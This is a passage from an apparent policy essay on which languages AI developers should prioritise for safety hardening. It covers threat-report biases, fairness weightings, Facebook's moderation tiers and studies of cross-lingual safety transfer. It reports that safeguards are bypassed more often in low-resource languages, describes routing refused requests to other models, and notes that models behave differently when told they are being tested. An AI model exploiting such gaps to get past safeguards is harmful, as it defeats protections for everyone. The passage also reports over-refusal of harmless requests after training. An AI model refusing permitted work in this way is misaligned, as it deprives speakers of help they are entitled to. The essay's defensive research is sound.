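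Hardening a language can make it look more urgent than before, even if the attackers haven't changed. If a developer improves its monitoring in Chinese, it will catch more people who type Chinese, and its next report will contain more Chinese cases. Guru and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their risk scores. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% to 56% between the two halves of their study, and better detection may explain part of the rise.

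Companies also rely on tips from outsiders. A group that tracks Russian influence in Africa told Anthropic about an operation in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI told Anthropic about one in Kenya. Meta gave OpenAI the lead on the articles about African politics. Such tips will be more common for countries that somebody is already watching.

The choice of which cases to publish adds another bias. Anthropic says its published cases are the most notable and novel it has found, not typical misuse. A novice who asked a few clumsy questions about a toxin and was refused would probably not be among them, although the safeguards exist partly to stop such people.

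Regional blocks distort the counts in both directions. OpenAI blocks China and North Korea, and Anthropic blocks China, Russia and Iran, among others. Some people in these countries will use a local model instead, so the reports undercount them. Those who get in by hiding their location have already broken a rule, which gives the company a reason to ban them and perhaps to look more closely. Anthropic banned the accounts in both toxin cases for evading its regional rules. Someone doing the same research in a country that Anthropic serves would not have drawn attention that way.

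Capable actors can also work where the company can't see them. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against a Japanese politician, and ChatGPT refused. The user later asked it to polish a status report, which showed that the campaign had gone ahead anyway. According to the user's other reports, teams in the province had experimented with Chinese models that they ran themselves. In one of Anthropic's biological cases, a platform for researchers sent requests to other companies' models when Claude would refuse them. A company's own report therefore covers only the languages of people who still used its model for something.

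Analysts tallying the languages threat actors use should count operations rather than accounts. One person in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news in Bengali. Counting accounts would give Bengali 29 entries for a single operation.

### Evidence that could stand in

Past attacks with chemical or biological weapons resemble the threat more closely, but there have been few. In 1984 followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh made more than 700 people ill in Oregon by contaminating salad bars with salmonella. The Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001, and the FBI concluded that an American government scientist had sent them. Islamic State later used chemical weapons in Iraq and Syria.

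The main languages of these attackers were English, Japanese and Arabic. No one typed Japanese or Arabic in the eleven operations above, so including past attackers would add two languages to those found in the threat reports.

Four attacks can't support a ranking either. A group's scientists may also use a different language with a chatbot than the group uses every day. Aum's scientists, for example, had university training and could presumably read papers in English. All these attackers also worked without AI. If AI raises the risk by helping people who would otherwise have lacked the skill, the next attackers may come from groups that have never tried before, and the languages of past attackers would be a poor guide to theirs.

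Anthropic mentions Biopreparat, a Soviet state program to develop biological weapons that employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed their work was basic or defensive research. Researchers in a similar program today would write to an AI in whatever language they normally use for science, and many of their requests would look like ordinary research. Knowing which governments have such programs would suggest some languages, but millions of harmless scientists and students use those languages too.

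A developer's own logs are the best substitute. The developer could take the requests for help with weapons that reviewers have confirmed as serious, including those the model refused, and count them by the language they were typed in. Refused requests rarely appear in threat reports, but they show which languages people try.

The developer would then need to correct for differences in how often its monitoring catches misuse in each language. It can run a set of test conversations, known to be dangerous, through its monitoring in each language and record the share it flags. Suppose it flags 80% of them in English and 20% in Hausa. If reviewers have confirmed eight real cases in English and four in Hausa, the corrected estimates are 8/0.8 = 10 for English and 4/0.2 = 20 for Hausa, which puts Hausa first even though English has more confirmed cases.

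The true detection rates are probably lower than those measured on test conversations, because real attackers hide their purpose better. With only four confirmed cases, the estimate for Hausa could easily be off by half, and with none the method can't produce a useful estimate. This correction is still better than counting case studies, and only the developer can do it. A funder could ask for the results as a condition of paying for work in a language, or pay native speakers to review a sample of conversations that the monitoring did not flag.

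### Adding languages without removing any

A developer should use evidence about threat actors only to add languages to the list, never to remove them. One well-documented operation is enough to add a language if the actor typed in that language and sought serious harm. Adding a language means testing it with requests about weapons and cyberattacks to measure how often they bypass the safeguards and how useful the answers are. If the safeguards hold, the language needs no further work for now.

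Further cases in the same language should count for little, because they may reflect better detection. If a report gives only the language operators speak, or the language of documents they would read themselves, it is weaker evidence but can still justify a quick test. The language of propaganda or scam messages should not count.

By this rule, Chinese, Russian, Persian and Korean belong on the list alongside English. The seven languages in Anthropic's published test of Fable 5.1 include all of these except Persian. Anthropic's own report gives the language typed for only three of its 37 cases, and it was Persian in two of them. Five of the 37 cases involve actors linked to Iran. Adding Persian is the clearest change that the threat reports support. Japanese is worth at least a quick test on historical grounds, and so is Arabic if a developer doesn't already cover it.

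None of these is a language with little text and few speakers, so using this criterion makes a list based on catastrophic risk differ more from one based on fairness. The criterion rests on some of the weakest evidence available, which is a reason not to use it to move languages such as Hausa or Javanese down the list. Adding a language can also disadvantage its speakers. Several of the Iranian operations spied on Iranians, and a developer that simply made its model refuse more in Persian would make it less useful to the people those operations targeted.

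A language that appears in no report should keep the priority that its bypass rate and the other criteria give it. A developer may have no cases in Hausa because nobody is using Hausa to seek dangerous help, or because the developer's monitoring can't recognize such requests in Hausa.

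## Counting speakers and deciding what fairness requires

The number of people who speak a language is a poor guide to the risk of catastrophic misuse in it. A developer with little evidence about attackers may still rank languages this way, because speaker counts are free and exist for nearly every language, while nobody knows how many people would ask a model for help with a weapon in Hausa, for example. Speaker counts are more useful for judging fairness, but only after the developer has decided what fairness requires.

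### What a speaker count measures

The simplest use of a speaker count is to estimate how many people a repair would serve. The estimate is imprecise because many speakers have no internet access, and others use a second language with a chatbot. The usual counts also have gaps. In *GlobalBench*, a project that tracks language technology around the world, Song, Cui and colleagues (2023) count only first-language speakers. They acknowledge that this leaves out everyone who learned a language later, which includes most Swahili speakers. A developer can count its own users instead, but people avoid a model that works badly in their language, so low use may be a result of neglect.

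A count of speakers can also represent the possible victims of everyday harm, such as scams. A scammer can write to the model in one language and ask for a scam in another, so a developer who wants to protect Tagalog speakers from fraud has to check Tagalog output as well as Tagalog requests.

None of this applies to mass harm, because one user can cause a catastrophe and the victims may speak any language. Even a group of five million speakers could easily include someone like the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters.

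A language's number of speakers does matter somewhat for single-language attackers. If every speaker were equally likely to become an attacker, each language's share of these attackers, w, would be proportional to its number of speakers. But people able to attempt a biological attack are rare and have unusual training, so their languages may not match the general population's. Speaker counts are therefore at best a fallback for estimating w. They are irrelevant for attackers who switch languages, since those attackers needn't speak the language they use.

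### A formula for weighing speakers

Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, proposed a way to compromise between counting people and counting languages. Each language gets a weight:

weight = (speakers)^a / (sum of (speakers)^a over all languages)

Every person counts equally when a is 1, and every language counts equally when a is 0. Values in between favor large languages, but less than in proportion to their size.

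Blasi and colleagues multiply each language's weight by how well a technology works in it, then add up the results to get a global score. They applied this to tasks such as translation and question answering, but a developer can also use it for safeguards. Fully closing a language's safety shortfall would raise the global score by the language's weight times the shortfall, so the developer can rank languages by that amount.

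Suppose a developer covers three languages with 1,000 million, 100 million and 10 million speakers. Their safeguards fall 2, 10 and 20 percentage points short of the developer's target. With these invented figures, the products are:

| Speakers | Shortfall | a = 1 | a = 0.5 | a = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 million | 2 points | 1.80 | 1.41 | 0.67 |
| 100 million | 10 points | 0.90 | 2.23 | 3.33 |
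| 10 million | 20 points | 0.18 | 1.41 | 6.67 |

The largest language comes first when a is 1, the middle one when a is 0.5 and the smallest when a is 0. The middle language stays first for any a between about 0.3 and 0.7, so the developer can tell that it belongs near the top without choosing an exact value.

Choosing *a* is an ethical decision because it determines how much each speaker counts, which is the language's weight divided by its number of speakers. At *a* = 0.5, one speaker of the smallest language counts as much as 10 speakers of the largest, and at *a* = 0 as much as 100. Song and colleagues use 0.4 to balance the two aims, which would make the ratio about 16 to 1. They don't derive 0.4 from any principle, and doing so would be hard.

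Real rankings move the same way. Blasi and colleagues found that, at a = 1, Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish were among the top priorities, although technology already served them fairly well. Intermediate values raised the priority of languages such as Amharic, Bengali, Yoruba, Urdu and Oromo. Values near 0 favored very small languages, including North Sami and Warlpiri.

The formula has two weaknesses that matter for safety. First, the result depends on what counts as a language. If a developer splits a language of 400 million speakers into four dialects of 100 million each, their combined weight stays the same at a = 1 but nearly doubles at a = 0.5. Arabic has about 30 dialects, so splitting it could change its rank considerably. Second, treating a language as a single unit can hide differences within it. Blasi and colleagues found that question answering worked about 10% less well for speakers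 of coastal Swahili in Tanzania than for Swahili speakers in Kenya.

Missing data can also distort the ranking. Song and colleagues give a language a score of zero if nobody has submitted results for it, which is why Mandarin ranked as the most underserved language for machine translation. The rule encourages researchers to build tests, as Song and colleagues intended. But a developer who used it to choose which languages to harden would get a list of widely spoken, untested languages, and might pay to harden some that only needed testing.

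### Four ideas of fairness

*Lecture II* (2024), a philosophical lecture on online platforms, gives a reason to ask a company to divide its safety work fairly. It argues that when a central authority distributes a limited good, people have a right to a just share of it. The lecture is about attention, but safety work is also limited, and for a closed model the developer alone distributes it.

People who agree that the shares should be just can still disagree about what justice requires. One view is that every user should get equal protection. Nobody chooses their first language, and a Zulu speaker who pays the same subscription as an English speaker can reasonably expect the same safeguards. With a limited budget, the natural way to apply this view is to count everyone's exposure to harm equally, which corresponds to a = 1.

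Taken literally, though, equality can be achieved by making some people worse off. Philosophers call this leveling down, and *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) treats it as a serious problem for the view that equality is good in itself. No developer would weaken its English safeguards to match its Zulu ones, but it might close the safety gap by withdrawing the model from Zulu speakers, leaving them worse off. A minimum standard avoids this problem. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes one that requires every group to end up above a set threshold. If the developer in the example tolerated a shortfall of up to 5 points, it would work on the two smaller languages and leave the largest alone.

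Another view gives priority to the worst protected. A ten-point improvement arguably matters more to people whose safeguards fail 40% of the time than to those whose safeguards fail 15% of the time. The strictest version of this view, which *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) traces to the philosopher John Rawls, calls for making the worst-off as well off as possible. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) raises the concern that users of the least-resourced languages may get systematically weaker protection.

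The strict form would require a developer to choose a one-point improvement in the worst-protected language over a nine-point improvement in the next worst, which few people would accept. A milder form gives extra weight to gains for the worse off but still counts gains for everyone else.

Either form requires the developer to know which language is worst protected, but a language can come last in a test by chance. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, recommend shuffling the results among the languages many times to see how large a gap chance alone produces.

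A third position, which corresponds to a = 0, is that language communities deserve equal standing whatever their size. If people can use AI safely only in a major language, speakers of a small one have another reason to stop using their own, and measures of individual users' risk don't capture that loss to the community. In the example, this position gives the same order as priority to the worst protected, but the two can differ when the developer compares projects. If the same money would close either 8 points of the middle language's shortfall or 5 points of the smallest one's, equal standing puts the middle language first, while strict priority to the worst protected puts the smallest first.

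It is hard to give thousands of languages equal standing. In Song and colleagues' data, systems that pick out names in text covered the first languages of 59% of the world's people. Their global score was 0.45 out of 1 when languages were weighted by number of speakers, but 0.007 when every language counted equally. A developer guided by the equally weighted score would spend most of its effort on languages in which its model can barely hold a conversation.

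The last idea is to repair past neglect. Blasi and colleagues found that the economic output of a language's speakers predicted the number of research papers about it better than the number of speakers did. Papers that covered a wider range of languages didn't get more citations, so researchers had little career incentive to cover more languages. If Oromo is poorly served because its speakers are poor, leaving it at the bottom of the list continues an unfairness that earlier choices created.

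A history of neglect gives a reason to prefer one of two languages with the same size and shortfall, which the other ideas don't. But a developer founded in 2021 may reply that it isn't responsible for decades of research funding. A language neglected in the past also may not need help now, since safety work in related languages may already have made models safer in it.

### Whether small languages are worth the money

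The obvious objection to all but the first of these views is that spending on small languages may protect fewer people. In the example, closing the smallest language's 20-point gap helps 10 million people, while closing the largest language's 2-point gap helps 1,000 million. Multiplying people by points gives 200 million for the smallest language and 2,000 million for the largest, ten times as much.

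This assumes that both repairs cost the same. If the money that closes the whole gap in the smallest language would improve the largest by less than 0.2 points, the smallest language should come first even when every person counts equally. Such a small improvement is quite possible when a developer has already done the easy work in its main languages.

Christian Schlaepfer, a former Swiss diplomat, argues in a piece for CEPA, a policy research center, that markets are unlikely to pay for neglected languages and that governments must step in. Schlaepfer also thinks large investments in thousands of languages are unrealistic, and wants policymakers to set criteria for identifying those that would bring the most benefit to the most people. By that standard, Bengali or Urdu would rank well above Warlpiri. A funder who cares about Warlpiri speakers might do more for them by paying for something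 other than hardening.

### How hardening can be unfair

In all these arguments, safety work is a benefit to the people who speak the language. That is true of safeguards against bad medical advice, but safeguards against weapons benefit everyone. If the work is clumsy, however, the harm falls on the language's own speakers.

One cost is the loss of useful answers. *How I Aligned Your Model* trained several small open-weight models on harmful and harmless requests in many languages. This table gives the results before training and after two stages of it:

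| Model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% |

Apertus improved on both measures, so hardening doesn't have to make a model less helpful. Olmo became much safer but refused seven times as many harmless requests. These requests closely resembled harmful ones, and human raters agreed that they were harmless only 65% of the time, so Olmo probably lost less helpfulness than the increase suggests.

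Suppose people send Olmo 10,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful and 200 are harmless but look harmful. Based on Olmo's result, the training might prevent about two harmful answers and cause about 34 extra refusals. Those refusals are worth accepting if the two answers would have helped someone make a weapon, but not if they would have explained how to pick a lock.

The same push toward caution can burden speakers of some languages more than others. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) told four open-weight models that they were taking a safety test. In five Indian languages, refusals of harmful requests rose by 14.4 percentage points, and refusals of harmless ones rose from 6.9% to 11.3%. In English, refusals of harmless requests rose by only 1.1 points. Telling a model that it is being tested isn't the same as safety training, but the results suggest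 that when these models became more cautious, they were worse at telling harmless requests from harmful ones in the Indian languages than in English.

A model can also serve some speakers worse in ways that its refusal rate doesn't measure. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) took two Llama models whose safeguards had been removed and trained them to refuse harmful requests in up to 12 European languages. The smaller model's writing became less fluent and less correct, especially in languages with less text, such as Latvian and Slovenian. When trained only in English, it also replied much less often in the language of the question. The safest existing model they tested, gpt-oss-20b, almost always wrote its refusals in English, whatever language the user wrote in, so someone who doesn't read English might not know that it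 had refused.

In *TukaBench* (2026), models often refused close to half of harmless requests, and gave more irrelevant or incoherent answers in African languages than in English. But excess refusals are sometimes more common in a larger language. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral requests in English, many of them about race or ethnicity, and none in Swahili.

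#### Treating speakers as suspects

Monitoring creates a different kind of unfairness, because it can cast suspicion on innocent people. Suppose one conversation in a million is a real attempt to get help with a weapon. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations in English and 0.3% in Persian, it will flag about 1,000 innocent conversations per million in English and 3,000 in Persian. In both languages, nearly everyone it flags is innocent, but Persian speakers face three times the risk of a ban or an investigation.

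Those rates are invented, but the problem appears even when harm is far more common. *SITO* (2026) tested a commercial safety filter and estimated that, in three categories including bullying, only 18% to 36% of its flags would be correct if 1% of messages were harmful. The filter wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless texts in Ukrainian, compared with 1.3% in English. The uncertainty ranges overlap, and deliberately tricky examples may explain much of the difference.

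A filter can also flag a culture's ordinary conversation as harmful. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in Arabic, warns that a model such as GPT-5.6 Terra could wrongly flag religious discussion of modesty and neutral debate about gender roles. A filter for weapons content might similarly flag a farmer's question about pesticides or a student's question about a disease common in the region.

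Sabadin and colleagues argue that systems wrongly flag harmless speech and miss real harm for the same reason: they judge messages more by their words than by what the messages do. They tested five open systems on hate speech in 11 languages. One of them, PolyGuard, flagged 69% of tricky harmless cases in Arabic, the highest rate of any language, and missed 16% of hateful messages that contained no obvious slurs. In English it missed fewer than 1% of those. PolyGuard was built to check requests to chatbots, so detecting hate speech wasn't its normal job. Still, the result is a reason not to respond to poor performance in a language by making the filter stricter, since that may silence more people without making the filter better at recognizing harm.

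Counting only wrongful flags can also hide neglect. A simple list of offensive words flagged just 4% of the harmless Arabic cases, but it missed all the subtle hateful messages. The developer needs to see both error rates for each language before concluding that hardening has helped its speakers.

### Facebook's tiers

The closest precedent for ranking languages is the way Facebook divided its content moderation among countries. Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed internal documents about it in 2021. According to Platformer's *The tier list*, Facebook sorted countries by priority for election protection at the end of 2019:

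| Tier | Countries | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Brazil, India, United States | "War rooms" with continuous monitoring |
| 1 | Germany, Indonesia, Iran, Israel, Italy | Similar, with less enforcement and fewer alerts |
| 2 | 22 others | No war rooms |
| 3 | Everywhere else | Review only if moderators passed a case up |

Facebook also kept a list of countries at risk of violence. According to the company's own account, *Our Approach to Maintaining a Safe Online Environment in Countries at Risk* (Sissons and Isaac, 2021), it reviewed the list every six months using data on conflict, how central Facebook was to each country, and current events such as elections.

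The sorting itself was defensible. Miranda Sissons, then Facebook's director of human rights policy, told Platformer that it followed United Nations principles, under which companies should address harms according to their scale, severity and whether they can be effectively remedied. Those criteria are sensible for languages too. Sissons also pointed out that Facebook had native speakers moderating posts in more than 70 languages, while the UN has six official ones.

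A high tier did not guarantee that Facebook had working tools for a country. India was in the top tier, yet Facebook's investigators reported that much hateful content went undetected because the company lacked classifiers for Hindi and Bengali. In 2020 Facebook rated Myanmar, Pakistan and Ethiopia among the countries at highest risk, but had no misinformation classifiers for them. Ethiopia, which was entering a civil war, had no hate speech classifier either. Ranking countries instead of languages probably made such gaps easier to miss, because a country could get a war room in which few people read the languages being used to incite violence.

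Facebook was also slow. Once it had made a country a priority, it typically needed a year to build hate speech classifiers and improve enforcement. An internal note recommended building classifiers for places with lasting violence and using quicker tools elsewhere. By October 2021, Sissons and Isaac could list seven languages with automatic hate speech detection, including Hindi, Bengali, Amharic and Burmese, but it came late for people in Myanmar and Ethiopia. Sabadin and colleagues cite a Facebook-commissioned review that concluded the company had not done enough before 2018 to stop people using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar.

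Facebook did not distribute its moderation effort in proportion to its users. The National Endowment for Democracy's *Digital Directions* (2021) cites a report that 13% of the staff hours spent moderating misinformation went to places outside the United States, where 90% of users lived. By that measure, an American user got about 60 times as much moderation time as a user elsewhere. MultiLingual's *Facebook linguistic gaps allow hate speech to spread, don’t match demographic realities* notes that Bengali alone has more speakers than German and Japanese combined. Even a simple ranking by number of speakers would have given Hindi and Bengali higher priority, though it would have done little for Tigrinya.

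Publicity seems to have mattered more than size in Facebook's choice of which abuses to address. Wong (2021), in *the Facebook loophole that lets world leaders deceive and harass their citizens*, reported that the company neglected abuses in small and poor countries in favor of those that affected wealthy ones or drew press coverage. Mid-sized languages could also be neglected. New America's *Facebook’s Content Moderation Language Barrier* describes hateful comments about Roma people that stayed up in Romania, where most people used Facebook every week. An AI developer could also give publicity too much weight by hardening whichever language appeared in the latest news story about a jailbreak.

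Where Facebook enforced its rules heavily, ordinary speakers suffered. MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021) describes an internal report that moderators flagged inoffensive Arabic posts as terrorist content 77% of the time. This is presumably a share of the posts they flagged, since flagging three quarters of all ordinary Arabic posts is implausible. Instagram, which Facebook owns, briefly banned a hashtag for the Al-Aqsa Mosque because the company confused the mosque with a terrorist group.

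A later review by the consultancy BSR compared the company's treatment of Arabic and Hebrew content during the violence of May 2021. According to the digital rights group SMEX, BSR found that automated systems flagged potentially rule-breaking content much more often in Arabic than in Hebrew, partly because of errors in the classifiers for Palestinian Arabic. BSR found no evidence of intentional bias. The company, now called Meta, agreed to carry out 10 of the 21 recommendations in full and four in part, according to Lawfare.

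The Facebook precedent is a better guide to everyday AI harms than to catastrophic ones. Hate speech spreads through an audience that speaks the language, so Facebook could reasonably rank places by how many people were in danger there, but someone who asks an AI for help making a nerve agent doesn't need an audience. The practical lessons still apply to both kinds of harm. A developer should rank languages rather than countries, check that each high-priority language has working safeguards, and start slow repairs before a crisis.

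Facebook also kept its criteria secret and had no outside review, so people in Ethiopia couldn't challenge their place on the list. An AI developer has a better reason for secrecy, since a published ranking could point attackers to the least protected languages. The developer could still publish its criteria and let independent reviewers, including speakers of languages near the bottom of the ranking, see how it applied them.

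## Estimating what each repair costs and which other languages it protects

The language with the weakest safeguards isn't always the best one to harden first. What counts is how much risk a project removes for the effort it takes, and work in one language can protect others through transfer. Suppose the bypass rate is 30% in Hausa, 25% in Urdu and 20% in Hindi. This table gives invented effects of safety training in each language, in percentage points:

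| Train in | Weeks of work | Hausa falls by | Hindi falls by | Urdu falls by | Total per 10 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 20 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Hindi | 10 | 2 | 15 | 12 | 29 |
| Urdu | 15 | 1 | 6 | 20 | 18 |

Hausa is the most exposed, but the Hindi project reduces exposure the most per week of work because it takes less time and also improves Urdu, a close relative. The total counts all three languages equally. A developer worried about single-language attackers would multiply each reduction by the language's u and by w, the language's share of those attackers.

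The order of the projects changes for attackers who switch languages. If answers are equally useful in all three languages, these attackers use Hausa, and the Hindi project lowers the highest rate available to them only from 30% to 28%. The Hausa project lowers it to 24%, the new rate in Urdu, which becomes their best option. Doing both projects lowers it to 12%, which is twice the reduction per week of the Hausa project alone. To calculate this for real languages, a developer has to know how far safety training in one language carries over to others.

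### Training in 44 languages at once

The best evidence on this comes from *How I Aligned Your Model*, an October 2026 study from ETH Zurich. Its researchers needed harmful requests in many languages, but the models that could translate them tend to refuse. So they had a model replace the harmful words in each request with labeled blanks, then translated the harmless sentence that remained and filled the blanks in the new language. A blank for an illegal substance can hold the name of a drug or a kitchen spice, so each template produces both requests the model should refuse and similar ones it should answer. Some versions use local groups and institutions. Other models then checked the results.

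This process turned 2,500 English requests into more than a million prompts in 44 languages. Safety training used about 410,000 examples, roughly 9,000 per language, split about evenly between harmful and harmless. The researchers mixed these with 1.85 million ordinary examples so that the models would keep their other skills. The models learned first from sample answers, then from pairs of better and worse answers.

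The test used 200 different harmful requests in 60 languages, 16 of which were not in the safety training. These are the average bypass rates before and after, leaving out English:

| Model | 43 trained languages | 16 left-out languages |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.2% → 1.1% | 11.0% → 2.3% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 24.3% → 2.8% | 15.1% → 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0% → 2.0% | 16.0% → 2.1% |

Most of the benefit carried over, and it held up when the researchers disguised the requests with published jailbreak techniques. On those disguised requests, Apertus's bypass rate fell from 31.8% to 0.2%. But the training data also included disguised requests, so an unfamiliar technique might succeed more often.

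Results for individual languages were less even:

| Language | In training | Apertus | Olmo | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persian | Yes | 8.5% → 0.5% | 31.7% → 2.0% | 16.3% → 1.8% |
| Swahili | Yes | 13.9% → 1.4% | 20.3% → 1.0% | 16.8% → 2.6% |
| Yoruba | Yes | 26.7% → 1.2% | 15.7% → 2.6% | 20.4% → 2.4% |
| Amharic | Yes | 31.8% → 1.3% | 5.8% → 23.1% | 15.3% → 3.6% |
| Urdu | No | 7.6% → 1.3% | 25.8% → 5.2% | 22.8% → 1.5% |
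| Hausa | No | 11.1% → 6.9% | 19.4% → 6.0% | 8.7% → 3.6% |
| Zulu | No | 12.4% → 9.7% | 16.7% → 3.2% | 26.9% → 6.4% |

For Apertus, the other 14 left-out languages ended at an average of 1.4%, close to the 1.1% for trained languages. Nearly all of the difference between left-out and trained languages therefore comes from Hausa and Zulu, the only two left-out languages from sub-Saharan Africa. Ten of the 16 left-out languages are European, and several have close relatives among the trained languages, as Bosnian does in Croatian and Serbian. The study is strong evidence that Bosnian doesn't need a project of its own, but much weaker evidence about African languages. Even training on Swahili, a relative of Zulu, did little for Zulu in Apertus.

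Olmo gave more harmful answers in Amharic after the training, even though the training included Amharic. Olmo may have understood too little Amharic to give harmful answers before, or the figure may be unreliable. The researchers excluded answers they couldn't grade, which left fewer than 30 answers from the trained Olmo in at least one language.

The training also made the models worse in ways that a count of harmful answers doesn't measure. Olmo's refusal rate for harmless requests in Swahili rose from 0.3% to 45.1%. Llama's score on a test of school math fell from 84.0% to 68.5%, and Apertus's from 63.3% to 51.4%. The researchers suspect that the ordinary examples they mixed in weren't good enough. A commercial developer would probably find such a loss harder to accept than the computing bill, and it would affect English speakers too.

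All the safety runs used the same 44 languages, so the study doesn't show how many were necessary. One of its comparisons suggests that fewer might be enough. A Llama model that Krasnodębska and colleagues had trained to refuse in European languages gave essentially no harmful answers in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, compared with 4.3% for ordinary Llama, but a model that refused everything would get the same score.

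### Why training carries over

Models seem to use much the same internal mechanism to refuse in every language. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, studied it by recording a model's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers, as it read each request. They averaged the activity for harmful requests and subtracted the average for harmless ones:

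refusal direction = mean activity (harmful) − mean activity (harmless)

The directions computed in different languages were nearly parallel. Strengthening the English direction inside Gemma-2-9B reduced bypass rates to zero in most of the 14 languages tested, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. Directions from German and Thai worked about as well as the English one.

Wang and colleagues argued that the remaining failures occur because the model's internal representations separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English. Their figures only partly support this. In Llama-3.1-8B, their measure of separation was higher for Yoruba (0.32) than for German (0.22), yet the model complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and under 4% in German.

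*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, June 2026) offers a different explanation. The researchers tested three open models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, but only 43.9% in six low-resource ones: Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

They then scored each request by how far the model's activity pointed in the harmful direction, which they had computed from high-resource languages alone. For most languages, a harmful request scored higher than a harmless one more than 85% of the time. But both kinds of request scored lower in low-resource languages, so harmful requests often didn't reach the level at which the model refuses.

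If that is the problem, the repair is to recalibrate the detector for each language. Aziz and colleagues trained a small classifier on the model's activity in high-resource languages and adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. When the classifier flagged a request, they strengthened the harmful direction. Refusals of harmful requests in the six languages rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless ones rose from 9.8% to 12.7%. The models ran at most 2.2% slower.

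A native speaker could check 64 examples in a day or so. But the models still failed to refuse a third of harmful requests, for reasons that differed by model. In Gemma, 94% of these failures were requests the classifier had missed, so better calibration could fix most of them. In Qwen, 68% were requests the classifier had flagged but the model answered anyway, and fixing those probably requires further training. The method also requires access to the model's internals, and the tests covered only models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

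The most useful lesson for a developer is to check, before choosing a repair, whether the model's activity separates harmful from harmless requests in the target language. If it does in Khmer, a few examples may help a lot. If it doesn't, the model probably needs to learn more Khmer first.

Another repair that takes little compute is to edit some of a model's weights directly, without training. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) tested this on a very small Llama model with 313 harmful requests per language. Unsafe answers fell from 31 to 4 in Vietnamese but only from 179 to 144 in Bengali, and rose from 109 to 115 in Hebrew, so a developer who tested only Vietnamese would have greatly overestimated the repair's effect in the other two languages.

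### The discouraging result from 2024

An earlier study, *The Language Barrier*, suggested that safety training in low-resource languages was hardly worth the cost. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) translated English safety data into nine other languages and trained Llama 2 on all ten. The rate of harmful answers fell from 77.4% to 57.4% in high-resource languages, but only from 80.4% to 70.6% in low-resource ones. A second method, which rewarded the model for preferred answers, lowered the low-resource rate only to 78.0%. Training in a single low-resource language helped neither that language nor any other. They concluded that the model's original training data contained too little text in these languages.

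Newer results mostly overturn the practical conclusion. Shen and colleagues had little success training on Hausa and Urdu, among other languages. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, both improved in all three models without any safety training in either language.

The explanation may still be right. Their Llama 2 followed instructions in low-resource languages only about a quarter of the time, and newer models have been trained on far more text. The old result may still hold for languages that today's models handle as badly as Llama 2 handled Hausa. Kamba, a Kenyan language in the 2024 study, could be one, but nobody has repeated the test in Kamba. A developer can reasonably leave such languages for later, because the model's answers in them are unlikely to help an attacker much.

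### How costs grow with the number of languages

| Repair | What each extra language costs | Where it is weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Training data by native authors | The full cost of writing and review | Languages with few qualified writers |
| Translated training data | Checks by native speakers | Languages that translate badly |
| Multilingual classifier | Validation and correction | Languages outside its training data |
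| Translating before classifying | Checks on the translation; the main cost depends on the number of messages | Languages that translate badly |
| Account monitoring | Almost nothing, apart from reviewers who read the language | New accounts that behave normally |

Suppose native speakers need 20 weeks to write and review a training set in one language, while a translation pipeline takes 60 weeks to build, plus three weeks of checking per language. With these invented numbers, translation takes less time overall for four or more languages, and for 44 languages it takes 192 weeks instead of 880.

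Native authors are worth more for harms that differ from place to place. *How I Aligned Your Model* compared requests that had the same wording but either generic or local details, and both kinds got past safeguards about equally often. But of the harmful behaviors that succeeded in at least one version, fewer than half succeeded in both. Someone concerned with fairness therefore has good reason to pay for the local version, which covers harms such as regional slurs and extremist groups. For catastrophic misuse, translated data is probably enough in most languages, because the chemistry of a nerve agent is the same everywhere.

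#### Classifiers

A developer can train one classifier for many languages, but the advertised number of languages is a poor guide to what it covers. *PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier built from 1.9 million examples that covers 17 languages. About three quarters of the examples are machine translations, and people checked 50 items per language. The 17 include Chinese, Russian, Korean and Arabic, but not Persian or any language of sub-Saharan Africa.

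The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) claims support for 119 languages and dialects, but 13 languages supplied 94% of the training data, and the published tests cover only about 40. The 119 figure seems to describe what the underlying model can read. The classifier still did fairly well on a test of toxic prompts. On a scale where 100 means catching everything harmful and flagging nothing else, its largest version scored 92 in English and averaged 84 across 30 less common languages. WildGuard, an older classifier built for English, fell from 94 to 38. Indonesian made up more than 5% of Qwen3Guard's training data but scored only 75, so a language's share of the training data doesn't reliably predict how well the classifier handles it.

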